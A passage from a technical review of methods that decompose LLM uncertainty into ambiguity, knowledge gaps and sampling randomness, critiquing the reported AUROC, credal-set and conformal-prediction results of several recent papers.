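Several newer methods divide uncertainty more finely or use it to decide when to answer. Most of their tests involve little or no randomness.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty into three parts. They measure ambiguity by disagreement among five paraphrases, knowledge gaps by disagreement among five slightly different versions of the model, and sampling randomness by disagreement among five repeated answers. They tested how well each score predicts mistakes on TriviaQA and school mathematics problems, where each question has one right answer.

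On TriviaQA, the knowledge score had an AUROC of 0.50 for both models tested, no better than guessing, even though mistakes on trivia questions come mainly from ignorance. The ambiguity score had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.76. The five versions of each model used small add-ons trained on the same data with different random seeds, so they may have shared most of their mistakes.

The ambiguity label is also doubtful. One question used by Taparia and colleagues asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on December 10, 1993. It got a high ambiguity score because rewording it changed the model's answer. They suggest that a high score calls for clarification, but this question is already clear, and looking up the date would help more.

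*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) splits uncertainty into four parts. A model paraphrases a question, clarifies it, answers it and then checks the answer. The score for randomness is the difference in meaning between the paraphrased and clarified questions. It had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.53 for identifying questions that the model often got wrong. Guo and colleagues think the questions were too short and clear for the score to be useful. A good measure of ambiguity should be low on clear questions, even those the model often gets wrong, so we can't tell from this test whether the score works.

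*Uncovering Confident Failures* combines the variation in one model's answers with the disagreement among several models of similar size. The disagreement exposes errors that a single model repeats in every sample. The combined method predicts mistakes better than the variation alone, especially on tasks with nearly unique correct answers, where disagreement should work according to Tomov and colleagues' theory.

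Credal models keep a range of probabilities for each answer instead of an average. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) trains five versions of a model and records the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to each answer. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest of every alternative. Otherwise, it lists all the answers that remain plausible. For example, if Paris ranges from 60% to 80% and Lyon from 10% to 30%, it answers "Paris".

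On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. In a test of reading conversations, replacing the passage with the wrong one cut the share of single answers from 31–48% to 4–8%. The rule therefore responds sensibly to missing evidence, but Manchingal and colleagues did not test it on questions with known randomness. If all five versions gave each side of a fair coin 50%, the system would list both sides, just as it would list both meanings of "kichwa" if they all gave each meaning 50%. Both lists are reasonable, but they don't show which uncertainty more training could resolve.

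Azizi included ambiguous questions in two of six datasets. The method samples ten answers to each of five clarifications and uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for building a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method can give ignorance more or less weight than ambiguity when deciding how many answers to include. The sets contained about 2.2 answers on average with or without the ignorance term, so the weight made little difference.

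The target was to include the right answer 90% of the time, but the average across models and datasets was about 65%, mainly because the right answer often didn't appear among the 50 samples. Reweighting the two kinds of uncertainty can't add an answer that the model never produced.
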